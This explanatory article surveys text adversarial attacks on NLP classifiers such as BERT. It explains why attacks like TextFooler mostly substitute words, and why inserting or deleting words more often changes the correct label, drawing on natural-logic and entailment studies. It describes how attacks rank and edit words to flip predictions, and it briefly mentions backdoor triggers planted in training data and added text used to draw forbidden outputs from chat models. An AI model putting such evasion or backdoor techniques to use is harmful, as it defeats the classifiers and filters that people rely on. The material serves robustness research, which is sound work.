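# Why text adversarial attacks replace words more often than they add or delete them

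## What makes an edited text a valid adversarial example?

A text adversarial attack makes small changes to a text so that a machine-learning model gets it warong while the correct answer stays the same. The model under attack, called the victim model, is usually a classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews, spam and ordinary mail, or real and fake news. Spammers could use such edits to get past filters. Researchers write attacks to find out how easily a classifier can be fooled, and sometimes to strengthen it by training it on the texts it got wrong.

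The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where noise too faint to see can make a classifier label a picture of a pig an airliner. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introductory guide to an open-source library of attacks, explains that text has no equivalent, because two texts that nobody can tell apart are the same text. An attack on text therefore has to make a visible change that should not affect the classification. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, the paper that introduced the library. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". Any reader would still call the sentence praise, so the classifier was wrong.

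### The attack loop

Attacks usually find such edits by trial and error. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called TextFooler, which needs no access to the victim model's inner workings. It submits texts to the model and observes the predicted class and the model's confidence. It starts from a text that the model classifies correctly, meaning that the prediction matches the gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct. Gold labels can be crude. The Yelp review dataset, for example, labels reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, regardless of their wording.

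TextFooler first draws up an importance ranking. It deletes each word in turn and notes how far the victim model's confidence in the gold label falls. Write P(Y | X) for the model's confidence that text X has the gold label Y. The importance of a word w is then

I(w) = P(Y | X) − P(Y | X without w).

If removing w changes the prediction to another label Z, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence in Z, P(Z | X without w) − P(Z | X), to w's importance score. It drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them would break the grammar, and works through the remaining words in order. TextFooler deletes words only to measure their importance, and it discards the shortened texts. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists other ways to rank words. Some attacks replace each word with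 a neutral symbol, while others use the model's gradients if the attacker can see inside the model.

For each word on the list, TextFooler gathers up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence and discards any that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score. If any remaining candidates change the prediction, TextFooler picks the one closest to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the gold label and moves to the next word. On one-sentence film reviews, this procedure cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while changing about one word in six.

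The automatic score measures sentence similarity. An encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A score near 1 means the encoder represents the texts almost identically. TextFooler uses the encoder that Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) released in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, which produces 512 numbers per text. Similarity ratings from the encoder's more accurate version had a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard test.

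Other attacks take their candidate words from a masked language model, which predicts the words that fit a blank in a text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained such a model by picking 15% of the words and word fragments in running text at random, blanking out most of them, and having the model recover the originals from the context on both sides. The model's suggestions fit the context better than thesaurus entries do, but words with very different meanings can fit the same context. In "The service was ___ slow", for example, "never", "very" and "rather" all fit.

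Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal function that checks whether it has succeeded, a transformation that generates edits, constraints that rule out bad ones, and a search method that selects what to try next. With a different transformation, the same structure works for adding or deleting words instead of replacing them.

### Three edits to one review

An attack could edit the positive restaurant review "The service was never slow" by replacing a word or character (substitution), adding one (insertion), or removing one (deletion).

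| Edit | Result | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute "sluggish" for "slow" | The service was never sluggish | Positive |
| Delete "never" | The service was slow | Negative |
| Insert "once" after "never" | The service was never once slow | Positive |
| Insert "not" after "never" | The service was never not slow | Negative |

"Never not slow" means "always slow". The edits with "sluggish" and "once" leave the correct answer unchanged, which is called label preservation. Substitution does not guarantee it, since replacing "never" with "always" would reverse the review, just as the deletion does.

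Suppose the victim model predicts "negative" for all four edited reviews. "Never sluggish" and "never once slow" are valid adversarial examples because the model misclassifies them and the gold label is still correct for them. The model is right about "The service was slow" and "never not slow", but an attack program will still record four successes, because it carries over the gold label "positive" from the original without checking whether it still applies. In TextAttack's source code, the standard test for an attack on a classifier only compares the predicted class with the stored label, and any mismatch counts as a success. Roth and colleagues build the same assumption into their notation, in which the original and the edited text share one true label.

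Jin and colleagues' formula for a valid adversarial example requires a changed prediction and a similarity score above some threshold. It does not include the correct label of the edited text. Their paper does list unchanged human classification as a requirement, and they asked people to classify a sample of the edited texts, but only after the attack had finished, which was too late for the answers to affect its choice of edits.

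The attack success rate, the figure that papers report, relies on the unchecked label. It is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an edit that changes the prediction. In a worked example from the TextAttack guide, a classifier gets 157 of 200 film reviews right. The attack skips the other 43, which the model already gets wrong, and changes the prediction on 128 of the 157, a success rate of 81.5%. The calculation doesn't measure how many of those 128 edited reviews still deserve their gold label.

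An edited text is a valid adversarial example only if its original label is still correct, and human readers often judge that it isn't. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people film and service reviews that nine word-based attacks had altered. For 28.14% of the altered texts, the readers chose a different label from the gold one. They also departed from the gold label on about 11% of the untouched reviews, so the edits themselves account for roughly 17 percentage points. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) compared several attacks on sentiment classifiers and found that all of them gave up some of the original sentiment to succeed, which it described as a way to "cheat". A text with flipped sentiment reveals no weakness in the classifier, and adding it to the training data under its old label teaches the classifier a mistake.

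More recent attacks target new models, including large language models, but the checks on the edited texts have changed less. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports a success rate of 93.5% against the language model Qwen2.5 on one dataset, with a perturbation rate of only 1.1%. It evaluates the quality of its edited texts by semantic similarity and the rate of grammatical errors, neither of which measures whether the original label still applies. *LBA* (2026) comes closer by using GPT-4o to assess whether an attack worked by altering the original meaning, though this check is also applied to finished examples and relies on one model's judgement rather than a human reader's.

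### Label, meaning, grammar and suspicion

The literature contains four requirements for an edited text: it should keep the original's correct label, keep its meaning, be grammatical, and not make readers suspect tampering. Papers often combine these requirements. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which covers attacks on language-model classifiers, treats the label as part of the meaning, counting a sentence as adversarial if it preserves the original meaning and the model misclassifies it. Dyrmishi and colleagues separate the label from the meaning. They use "validity" only for the label, and "naturalness" for grammar, clarity of meaning and whether readers suspect tampering.

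*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful adversarial example as an edited text that achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies a set of constraints. The attacker chooses constraints to fit the situation from four kinds: semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion. The paper illustrates how each can be broken with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing the season to winter breaks the semantics constraint, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks grammaticality. A version with scrambled letters and a "5umm3r's day" breaks overlap because too many characters differ from the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks non-suspicion, because the first recorded use of "gonna" was in 1806, long after Shakespeare's death.

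How much the last of these matters depends on the reader. A sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. People who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and don't mind, but awkward wording can give away a phishing email.

None of the four criteria directly requires the correct label to stay the same. The semantics criterion is used instead, on the assumption that texts with the same meaning must have the same correct label. Morris and colleagues point out that this can fail for a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the label. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" means something different from Shakespeare's line, but it is still Early Modern English.

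In sentiment and topic classification, many edits change a text's meaning without changing its correct label, so requiring the same meaning is stricter than requiring the same label. For example, "The service was never rude" and "The service was never slow" make different claims, but both are praise. An inserted word nearly always adds something to what the sentence claims, so a judge who requires identical meaning will reject insertions that a judge who requires only the same label would accept. The meaning standard is hard to meet even for substitutions. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until human judges broadly agreed that the meaning had survived, its success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

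### How large is an edit?

Overlap constraints usually measure how far apart two texts are by edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turn one text into the other. In words, every edit in the table above has a distance of 1. In characters, counting spaces, replacing "slow" with "sluggish" takes six steps, deleting "never" takes six, inserting "once" takes five and inserting "not" takes four. Inserting "not" is therefore the smallest edit, yet it reverses the review. A cap on edit distance keeps the new text looking like the old one but doesn't ensure that it means the same thing.

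A simpler measure, Hamming distance, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It suits substitution because swapping one word for another leaves every other word in place. Inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length, so the measure no longer applies. For example, adding "Honestly" to the start of "The service was never slow" increases its length from five words to six. If the two texts are compared word by word anyway, they differ at every position, although the edit distance between them is still 1.

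## How rare are insertion and deletion, and where are they common?

Attacks that edit whole words to fool a classifier usually replace them. In the January 2024 version of their survey, Roth and colleagues write that an attack can replace, insert, delete, merge or reorder the tokens of a text, meaning its words, characters or other units. They call replacement the most prevalent of these. They give no count, but their table of examples consists almost entirely of ways to choose a replacement, such as thesaurus synonyms, common misspellings and emoji.

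*AdvExpander* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes insertion and deletion as "far less popular" than substitution because they are more likely to make an adversarial example invalid. This explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with neither a figure nor a citation. The paper's own attack inserts phrases, which it argues can find weaknesses that substitution misses. An attack that replaces "vehicle" has only a few synonyms to try, while one that expands "most people" could add "whom I interviewed", "in the neighborhood" or many other phrases.

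### A count of ready-made attacks

The TextAttack library gives a rough check on the pattern. Morris and colleagues stocked it with ready-made versions of published attacks, which users can run with a single command. Version 0.3.11, dated 14 August 2026, lists 21 of them. Sorted by the kind of edit they make, they look like this:

| Edits | Attacks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words only | A2T, Alzantot, BAE, BERT-Attack, Faster Alzantot, HotFlip, IGA, Kuleshov, LEAP, Morpheus, PSO, PWWS, Seq2Sick, TextFooler | 14 |
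| Replace names, places and numbers; form or expand contractions | CheckList | 1 |
| Replace, insert and merge words | CLARE | 1 |
| Delete words only | Input Reduction | 1 |
| Insert, delete, replace and swap characters | DeepWordBug, Pruthi, TextBugger | 3 |
| Add invisible or control characters, or swap in look-alikes | Bad Characters | 1 |

Two-thirds of the attacks only replace words. CLARE is the only one that inserts new words. Most attacks aim to change the model's prediction, but Input Reduction deletes words while keeping the prediction the same, which shows how little of the text the model needs to make it. No attack on the list is designed to change a prediction purely by deleting words.

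The count probably overstates how much substitution dominates. Faster Alzantot and IGA rework Alzantot's attack, and LEAP is a variant of PSO, so the fourteen substitution attacks amount to about eleven separate ones. The library also leaves out some of the insertions in the attacks it reproduces. BAE, which takes its candidate words from a masked language model, has four modes in the original paper: one replaces words, one inserts them, one does either, and one does both. According to TextAttack's documentation, the ready-made version only replaces words. HotFlip originally edited both characters and words, but the library reproduces only the word-level attack. The list also reflects what the library's developers chose to implement, which may differ from what researchers have published.

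The same library makes more use of insertion and deletion for data augmentation, which expands a model's training set with altered copies of its texts. One of the library's augmentation tools, EDA, combines word insertions, substitutions and deletions.

### From mixed edits to synonyms

Some of the earliest word-level attacks inserted, deleted and replaced words. Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, attacked one classifier that judged the sentiment of film reviews and another that guessed the gender of Twitter users. Their algorithm took words in order of importance and used the part of speech to choose which of the three edits to make.

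One of their examples starts from "The movie was fair", which they thought could count as positive or negative. They read "The movie was extremely fair" as negative, so a classifier that ignored "extremely" would get the new sentence wrong. But the inserted word makes negative the correct label, so if the original label was positive, the new sentence is not a valid adversarial example.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, also inserted, modified and removed text, and found that deletion alone was often too weak to fool a model. One of the models they attacked sorted short encyclopedia-style descriptions into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film. Adding the word "historic" to a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed the model's prediction from Company (99.7% confidence) to Building (88.6%). Removing "British" from a description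 of a television series cut the model's confidence in Film from 95.5% to 60.5% but did not change the prediction.

These are chosen examples rather than averages, but they point to a dilemma in deleting words. Removing the phrases that matter most to the model often damages the meaning, so Liang and colleagues removed only inessential words, such as some adjectives and adverbs, and those deletions often failed to change the prediction. Deletion worked better when they combined it with other edits. In one description of three roads in Boston, a deletion, an inserted sentence about Navy aircraft and a small change to a word succeeded together after each had failed alone.

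Synonym replacement soon became the standard approach. A 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for combinations of word swaps. It found candidate replacements using word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. TextFooler, from 2019, used the same kind of vectors.

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an improvement on earlier methods. They complained that misspelling words, erasing single words, and inserting or removing phrases all produced unnatural sentences. Shao and colleagues' objection was instead about validity.

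Researchers continued to develop insertion attacks. In 2019 Wallace and colleagues found "universal triggers", strings of words that cause errors when added to many different texts, although Shao and colleagues object that the strings are meaningless. BAE, CLARE and AdvExpander then offered more natural ways to insert words. But later researchers mostly chose substitution attacks as points of comparison.

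Recent work on classifiers follows the same pattern, at least in a small sample of papers. *destroR* (2025), which tests models for the Bangla language, describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines and treats both as substitution attacks. Its own attacks swap words or regenerate whole sentences. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces words until the text is far from the original, then restores the original words where the replacements contribute least. This second step is called "Removing Less Important Words", but it deletes nothing from the text.

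Tests of defences also favour word replacement. *RTD-Guard* (2026) presents a method for detecting adversarial texts and tests it on TextFooler, a stricter version of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE. It concentrates on word-level attacks because spell-checkers often catch character edits, while attacks that rewrite whole sentences succeed less often and preserve less of the meaning. It runs all four attacks in TextAttack, whose ready-made BAE only replaces words. A defence can therefore do well on a standard set of attacks without being tested on inserted words.

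### Adding and deleting characters

Insertion and deletion are common in character-level attacks. DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, insert, delete and replace characters, and swap neighbouring ones. The attack by Pruthi and colleagues (2019) makes much the same edits to imitate typing errors, taking its replacement letters from adjacent keys on the keyboard.

Readers can usually understand a misspelled word. In one of the TextAttack library's examples, deleting a letter turns "What I cannot create, I do not understand" into "What I cannot creae, I do not understand". Deleting that letter is much less likely to change the correct label than deleting a whole word such as "never". The misspelling may affect a model more than a reader. *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-generated text, explains that small character edits can disrupt how a model splits text into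 tokens.

The risk returns when the misspelling is another word. Samanta and Mehta deliberately looked for such cases, including "god" for "good", because readers notice ordinary typos and spell-checkers find them easily. Removing one letter in this way has the effect of a word substitution, and the new word may be unrelated to the old one.

Invisible characters avoid both problems. *WaveDetect* (2026), which introduces a detector of machine-written text, includes a test that inserts a zero-width space before and after every visible character. A text with 1,000 visible characters gains 2,000 invisible ones, so its edit distance from the original is very large, but it looks the same to a reader. The Bad Characters attack in the TextAttack library also uses invisible characters, along with control characters that delete or reorder the displayed text.

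### Tasks that tolerate added text

Attackers also add whole words and sentences freely when the correct answer doesn't depend on everything the text says. In 2005, for example, Lowd and Meek studied "good word" attacks, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail to get past a filter. The added words may make the message longer and stranger, but it is still spam as long as it delivers the advertisement. A film review gives an attacker less freedom, because an added sentence of praise or complaint can change the overall verdict.

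Attacks on detectors of machine-written text can use an even wider range of edits. The correct label depends on who or what wrote the text, so an edit can change the meaning completely without changing the label. *WaveDetect*'s tests include deleting "a", "an" and "the", and replacing some digits with random ones. Changing a date from 1998 to 1938 could make a sentence false, but a machine would still have written it. The word-level attacks in *Modeling the Attack* include random insertions and deletions, and even replacing words with their antonyms, which could easily change the correct label of a film review. Dropping a few articles doesn't change who wrote a text, though extensive rewriting by a person could eventually make its authorship unclear.

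Insertion is also a natural test for models that score texts. Search systems use retrievers to find passages that match a query and rerankers to put the best ones first. Reward models score a language model's answers, and developers use those scores to train the language model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin attacked all three kinds of model with inserted content in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026).

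In one test, they took a relevant passage or a good answer and inserted an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia or a collection of web passages. They counted any increase in the score as a success, reasoning that random text should not improve either one. In another test, run only on the search models, they inserted the query into an irrelevant passage. The attack succeeded if that passage then ranked first, even though repeating a question does not answer it.

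These tests avoid much of the difficulty with gold labels because the researchers know before the attack which passage is irrelevant and which sentence is random. The edited text therefore doesn't need to keep its original meaning. Tamber and colleagues report that inserted content exploits weaknesses that robustness to word substitutions does not cover well, so testing only with substitutions may miss some of them.

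Attacks on chat models often add text too, because they aim to draw out a forbidden output and have no gold label to preserve.

Deletion is used less consistently outside classification. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) includes an attack that tries to lower the confidence a language model expresses in its answers by replacing a token with a synonym, swapping it with its neighbour or deleting it. *T2VAttack* (2025), which attacks models that generate video from written prompts, considers substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. It uses substitution and insertion as its main attacks and leaves out deletion because deletion changed the prompt more noticeably, especially when the deleted word was important.

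## Why does adding or deleting a word so easily change the right answer?

Many words have synonyms, so an attack can often replace a word and keep the meaning of the sentence. Adding or deleting a word usually changes the meaning, because most words contribute something to it. Natural logic explains the difference more exactly. It is a method for determining whether one sentence follows from another by examining the edits that turn one into the other, without translating either into formal symbols.

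*Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) turned this idea into a program called NatLog, which breaks the difference between two sentences into substitutions, insertions and deletions, the same three edits that attackers use. *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009) then set out how each edit normally affects the meaning.

### Synonyms keep the meaning, modifiers change it

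The 2009 model treats meanings as sets. The word "crow" stands for the set of all crows, which lies inside the set of all birds. A sentence stands for the set of situations in which it would be true. Two expressions are equivalent (written ≡) if their sets are identical. If the set for x lies strictly inside the set for y (written x ⊏ y), x is more specific than y. If x and y are sentences, this means that x entails y, so y is true whenever x is.

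| Edit | Example | Effect on the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | couch → sofa | Equivalent |
| Replace a word with a broader term | crow → bird | More general |
| Replace a word with its opposite | hot → cold | Incompatible |
| Delete a modifier | red car → car | More general |
| Insert a modifier | sing → sing off-key | More specific |
| Insert a negation | did sleep → didn't sleep | Contradictory |

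Adding or deleting a word usually changes a sentence's meaning, whereas a synonym can preserve it by supplying the meaning of the word it replaces. For example, adding "red" before "cars" excludes cars of other colours, and deleting "red" includes them again. Substitution can also change the meaning, since most pairs of words are not synonyms, and people who rate the supposed synonyms used in attacks often find them flawed. But an attacker can at least look for a suitable synonym in a thesaurus.

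The effect of a modifier also depends on the rest of the sentence. In most contexts, a more specific phrase makes a more specific sentence: "She danced a tango" entails "She danced". Negation reverses the entailment, so "She didn't dance" entails "She didn't dance a tango". In symbols, if f is the context around a phrase and x ⊏ y, an ordinary context gives f(x) ⊏ f(y), while a negative one gives f(y) ⊏ f(x). Words such as "no", "few", "without" and "fail" also reverse it, as does the "if" part of a conditional.

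The 2007 paper gives the example "No case of indigenously acquired rabies infection has been confirmed", which in full covers only the past two years. Deleting the qualifiers gives "No rabies cases have been confirmed". This makes a much stronger claim, though it looks like a harmless summary, because it also denies cases caught abroad or confirmed earlier. Inserting a word under negation weakens a claim instead. "The service was never painfully slow" is fainter praise than "The service was never slow", because the service could still have been slow.

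In some contexts, adding or deleting a modifier produces a sentence that neither entails the original nor follows from it. For example, "Most guests were happy" doesn't entail "Most elderly guests were happy", or vice versa. An attack that inserts or deletes modifiers therefore has to account for the surrounding words. Replacing words with true synonyms avoids this problem because the sentence keeps its meaning in nearly every context, just as "not happy" means the same as "not glad".

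Attacks often make several edits to one text, and replacing several words with exact synonyms still preserves its meaning. Two deletions in an ordinary context make a sentence more general, but a deletion followed by an insertion can have almost any result. Deleting "red" from "red car" and then inserting "fast" gives "fast car", and neither phrase entails the other. In a simulation that picked relations between sentences at random, MacCartney and Manning found that it took an average of five steps to lose all information about how the first sentence related to the last. Real attacks rely on near-synonyms, which are less dependable. Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023), in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, point out that using several near-synonyms can make a sentence harder to understand.

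Grammar also limits the choice of edits. A synonym with the same part of speech usually fits where the old word was, but deleting "slow" from "The service was never slow" leaves an unfinished sentence. The same problem arises in backdoor attacks, a different kind of attack in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data so that a chosen word or phrase later controls its predictions. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on NLP Models*, Sun (2020) warns that adding a word may break a sentence's structure or change its meaning, and that deleting one breaks the structure more easily. Sun recommends adding adverbs, as in changing "happy" to "extremely happy", or deleting them, and rules out negation words.

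Adverbs are a reasonable choice of word to add, but they can still change the right answer. "Extremely" strengthens "happy" and leaves the sentiment positive. However, adding it to "I was not happy" gives "I was not extremely happy", which a fairly satisfied customer might write.

### Modifiers that add nothing and modifiers that cancel

Some insertions and deletions don't change the meaning. MacCartney and Manning generally treat auxiliary verbs and punctuation as having no meaning, so "is sleeping" counts as equivalent to "sleeps". A few longer phrases are nearly as safe to delete. "He managed to escape" and "he escaped" are true in the same situations, although the longer version suggests that escaping was hard.

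Insertions can be very effective when they add no meaning, and punctuation gives attackers the most freedom to make such insertions. Formento and colleagues cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 83.8% to 17.4% by inserting hyphens and apostrophes into words. The attack added no new words, so it was unlikely to change the correct label.

Other modifiers cancel or cast doubt on the word they modify. A former student is no longer a student, and an alleged spy may not be a spy. Deleting "former" can therefore make a true sentence false, though deleting most adjectives, such as "red" in "red car", would not. The 2007 version of NatLog made this mistake because it treated "former" like any other modifier. Deleting some verbs can also change the answer. For example, removing "refused to" from "he refused to fight" gives "he fought", which contradicts the original.

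A list of such words would help an attacker but would not be enough. In *So-Called Non-Subsective Adjectives*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch tested 60 adjectives that linguists expect to behave unusually, including "fake", "former" and "alleged". They deleted each adjective from ten news sentences and asked five people whether each shortened sentence followed from the original. They also asked whether the original followed from the shortened sentence, which tests the effect of inserting the adjective.

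Deleting words such as "alleged" and "expected" produced a sentence that followed from the original in 80% of cases. For example, an investigation into someone's alleged role is also an investigation into that person's role, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. With words such as "fake" and "mock", the result depended on the noun. People accepted that someone who took part in a mock debate took part in a debate, because a mock debate still contains arguments. They did not accept that a prisoner who suffered a mock execution suffered an execution.

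The direction of the edit also mattered, because inserting "fake" produced a contradiction more often than deleting it did. People often judged that a statement about a fake ID was also true of an ID, but when a sentence mentioned only an ID, they assumed it was genuine.

For comparison, the study included 100 randomly chosen adjective–noun pairs, nearly all of them ordinary. The results for these pairs matched the theory well. The shortened sentence followed from the original in 96% of cases. After an insertion, people could not tell in 73% of cases whether the longer sentence was true.

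### How often an added adjective is safe

*Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) is a larger study by the same researchers that focuses on insertion. They collected sentences from news, image captions, internet forums and fiction. In each collection, they picked the 100 nouns that appeared with the widest variety of adjectives, then the ten adjectives that most often accompanied each noun. They inserted each adjective into three sentences where the noun stood alone, avoiding sentences with obvious complications such as "not" and "every".

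Three people rated each pair of sentences. They assumed that the original was true and judged how likely the expanded version was to be true, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The researchers discarded pairs that any rater found nonsensical and pairs on which no two raters gave the same score, which left 5,560 pairs. When new raters judged a random tenth of the pairs, their scores agreed well with the first set (correlation 0.77).

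The researchers turned these ratings into a dataset for testing computer programs. In about 85% of its pairs, the expanded sentence did not follow from the original. In image captions, the vast majority of adjectives narrowed the meaning, but in forum posts 36% produced an equivalent sentence.

Two kinds of adjective were often safe to add. Some describe a typical example of the noun. For instance, people who read about a beach were willing to assume it was sandy. Others fit the assumption that things are important or genuine, so that a problem is probably current and an answer is probably correct. Context could also make an adjective safe by already supplying the information, as with "deadly" in a report of an attack that killed at least 12 civilians.

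Whether adding a given adjective changed the right answer depended on the noun. A baby is normally a little baby, but someone who has control does not have little control. Raters also used general knowledge. When they read that President Bush was travelling to Michigan to speak about the economy, they judged it false that he would speak about the Japanese economy, because they saw no reason for him to do that in Michigan.

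These judgements were hard to automate at the time. The best program tested reached 87% accuracy, only two points more than one that always answered that the expanded sentence didn't follow. A simple rule that gave each adjective its more common answer in the training data did better, reaching 92%, close to the 93% agreement between people. An attacker could judge many added adjectives correctly with a list that marks "possible" as usually safe and "brown" as usually unsafe, but would still misjudge cases like "little control".

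A pilot experiment suggests that deleting an adjective may lose less information than inserting one adds. The researchers compared sentences in which the writer had used an adjective with sentences into which the researchers had inserted it. When the writer had used the adjective, readers could often infer it from the rest of the sentence. For example, a sentence about investor confidence in "the U.S. financial system" is clearly about finance even without "financial". An insertion attack puts words where the writer didn't, so the rest of the sentence is less likely to imply them.

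These studies measured whether one sentence follows from another, not whether an edit changes the correct label. "It was a terrible film" entails "It was a film", but the shorter sentence is no longer a negative review. Many added details don't follow from the original sentence but leave its label unchanged, so the 85% figure overstates how often an inserted adjective changes the correct answer in an easier task.

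### The same edit in different tasks

Natural language inference is the task most closely tied to entailment. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as following from the premise ("entailment"), contradicting it ("contradiction") or doing neither ("neutral"). If the premise is "A man plays a guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "A man plays an instrument", the correct label is entailment, since a guitar is an instrument.

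Adding "old" to the hypothesis gives "An old man plays an instrument". The premise doesn't mention the man's age, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral, and a model that changes its prediction to neutral is right. Adding "old" to the premise instead gives "An old man plays a guitar on stage", which still entails that a man plays an instrument. A model that changes its prediction in this case is wrong, so the edited pair is a valid adversarial example.

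An entailment still holds if the premise becomes more specific or the hypothesis becomes more general. Deletion therefore has the opposite effect from insertion. Deleting "guitar-playing" from the hypothesis "A guitar-playing man is on stage" would be safe, but deleting it from a premise might remove the only evidence of an instrument.

Negation also reverses these rules. "No man plays an instrument" entails "No man plays a guitar on stage". Adding "old" to the hypothesis now preserves the entailment, because if no man plays an instrument, no old man plays a guitar on stage. But adding it to the premise instead breaks the entailment, because a young man might still be playing.

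The effect of adding a word also depends on the gold label. If a hypothesis contradicts the premise, making it more specific normally preserves the contradiction. MacCartney and Manning treat the premise "We were not permitted to smoke" as ruling out "We smoked". It also rules out "We smoked Cuban cigars". An insertion that would break an entailment can therefore leave the right answer unchanged when the gold label is contradiction.

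Other tasks place different demands on an edit:

| Task | Original text and correct answer | Safe edit | Unsafe edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Praise for a film's "landscape and setting" (positive) | Insert "underwater" before "landscape" | Insert "predictable" before "landscape" |
| Topic classification | "Virus spreads across Europe" (health) | Insert "quickly" after "spreads" | Insert "computer" before "virus" |
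| Paraphrase detection | "How do I learn guitar?" and "What is the best way to learn guitar?" (paraphrases) | Insert "classical" before "guitar" in both questions | Insert "classical" in only one question |
| Question answering | "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" (Stanford University) | Delete "for the Super Bowl" | Delete "Broncos" |

The word "predictable" comes from *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), for which people edited film reviews to reverse their sentiment, sometimes by inserting a modifier. Since they were trying to change the label, their edits show that adding a single word can change it, but not how often a randomly chosen word would. Many descriptive words, like "underwater", don't affect a sentiment label because it depends only on the writer's opinion.

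A one-word edit is usually even less likely to change a topic label. "Virus spreads slowly across Europe" would contradict the version with "quickly", but both are health stories. The label is at risk when the edit changes the subject, as adding "computer" does in a short headline. In a full article about hospitals and vaccines, the same insertion would look like a mistake, and the topic would probably remain clear.

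Paraphrase detection is stricter, because a small difference between the two questions can change the answer. Rules that make matching edits to both questions take advantage of this. An attacker has more freedom with pairs that already differ in meaning. For example, Shao and colleagues start with one question about the best way to send mass emails and another about sending them "without being aggravating". These questions are not paraphrases, and adding "despite higher fees" to one of them doesn't make them so.

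*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, 2021) provides a way to measure such differences. Sensitivity is the number of separate parts of a text where a change to that part alone could alter the correct output. Hahn estimated it for 15 language tasks and found higher values for the difficult tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, than for simple text classification. The measure doesn't separate insertions and deletions from substitutions, so it can't show which is most likely to change the right answer, but it supports the view that edits of any kind do so more easily in some tasks than in others.

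### Attacks aim at the most important words

Many attacks edit words in order of their importance to the model's prediction, so their deletions are more likely to change the right answer than deletions of words chosen at random.

A good sentiment classifier should be confident that "The service was never slow" is a positive review. When the attack removes "never" to measure its importance, the text becomes "The service was slow", and that confidence should drop sharply. The attack then puts "never" at the top of its list because the positive label depends on it.

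A substitution attack looks for another way to say the same thing, such as "not once" for "never", so a good synonym preserves the evidence that a deletion attack would remove. A deletion attack also needs no further search, because it already tested every one-word deletion when it ranked the words. If any of those deletions changed the prediction, the attack can report a success immediately.

But a correct model *should* change its prediction when the evidence disappears. The better the classifier, the more closely the words it relies on will match the words that determine the right answer, and the more of these successes will be false. Deletion is most informative when the model relies on the wrong words. In Liang and colleagues' television example, nationality had little to do with the label, so the fall in confidence after they deleted "British" pointed to a real weakness.

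Insertion has a similar problem. An attack that tries many words and keeps the one that most lowers confidence in a positive label will tend to favour "not" or "predictable" over "underwater", because those words should lower a sensible model's confidence. The same is true of substitution attacks, and one with no limits would readily replace "never" with "always". Restricting the candidates to synonyms removes many of these bad choices, but insertion and deletion have no equally simple restriction.

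Character-level attacks can change the right answer by deleting a single letter. Formento and colleagues mention a gender classifier, where deleting one letter turns "she" into "he". If the pronoun is the only clue in the sentence, an importance ranking would put "she" near the top, and the deletion would reverse the correct label. The same edit would rarely change the correct label in sentiment classification. In Sun's example, deleting a letter turns "The film's hero is a bore" into "The film's her is a bore", which is ungrammatical but still a complaint.

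### Deleting the words that seem unimportant

Deleting the words ranked least important isn't safe either, and *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) showed why. Input reduction, the paper's method, repeatedly removes the word that matters least to the model and stops before the prediction changes. The aim is to find cases where the prediction stays the same even though the text has lost the information that justified it, which is the opposite of the failure an ordinary attack looks for.

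The researchers used the method to shorten texts from three tasks: questions about written passages, questions about images, and the hypotheses in natural language inference. To find the shortest texts, they explored several sequences of deletions at once. The results were often only one or two words long, yet the models remained about as confident as before. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still gave the correct answer, with its confidence rising from 0.78 to 0.91.

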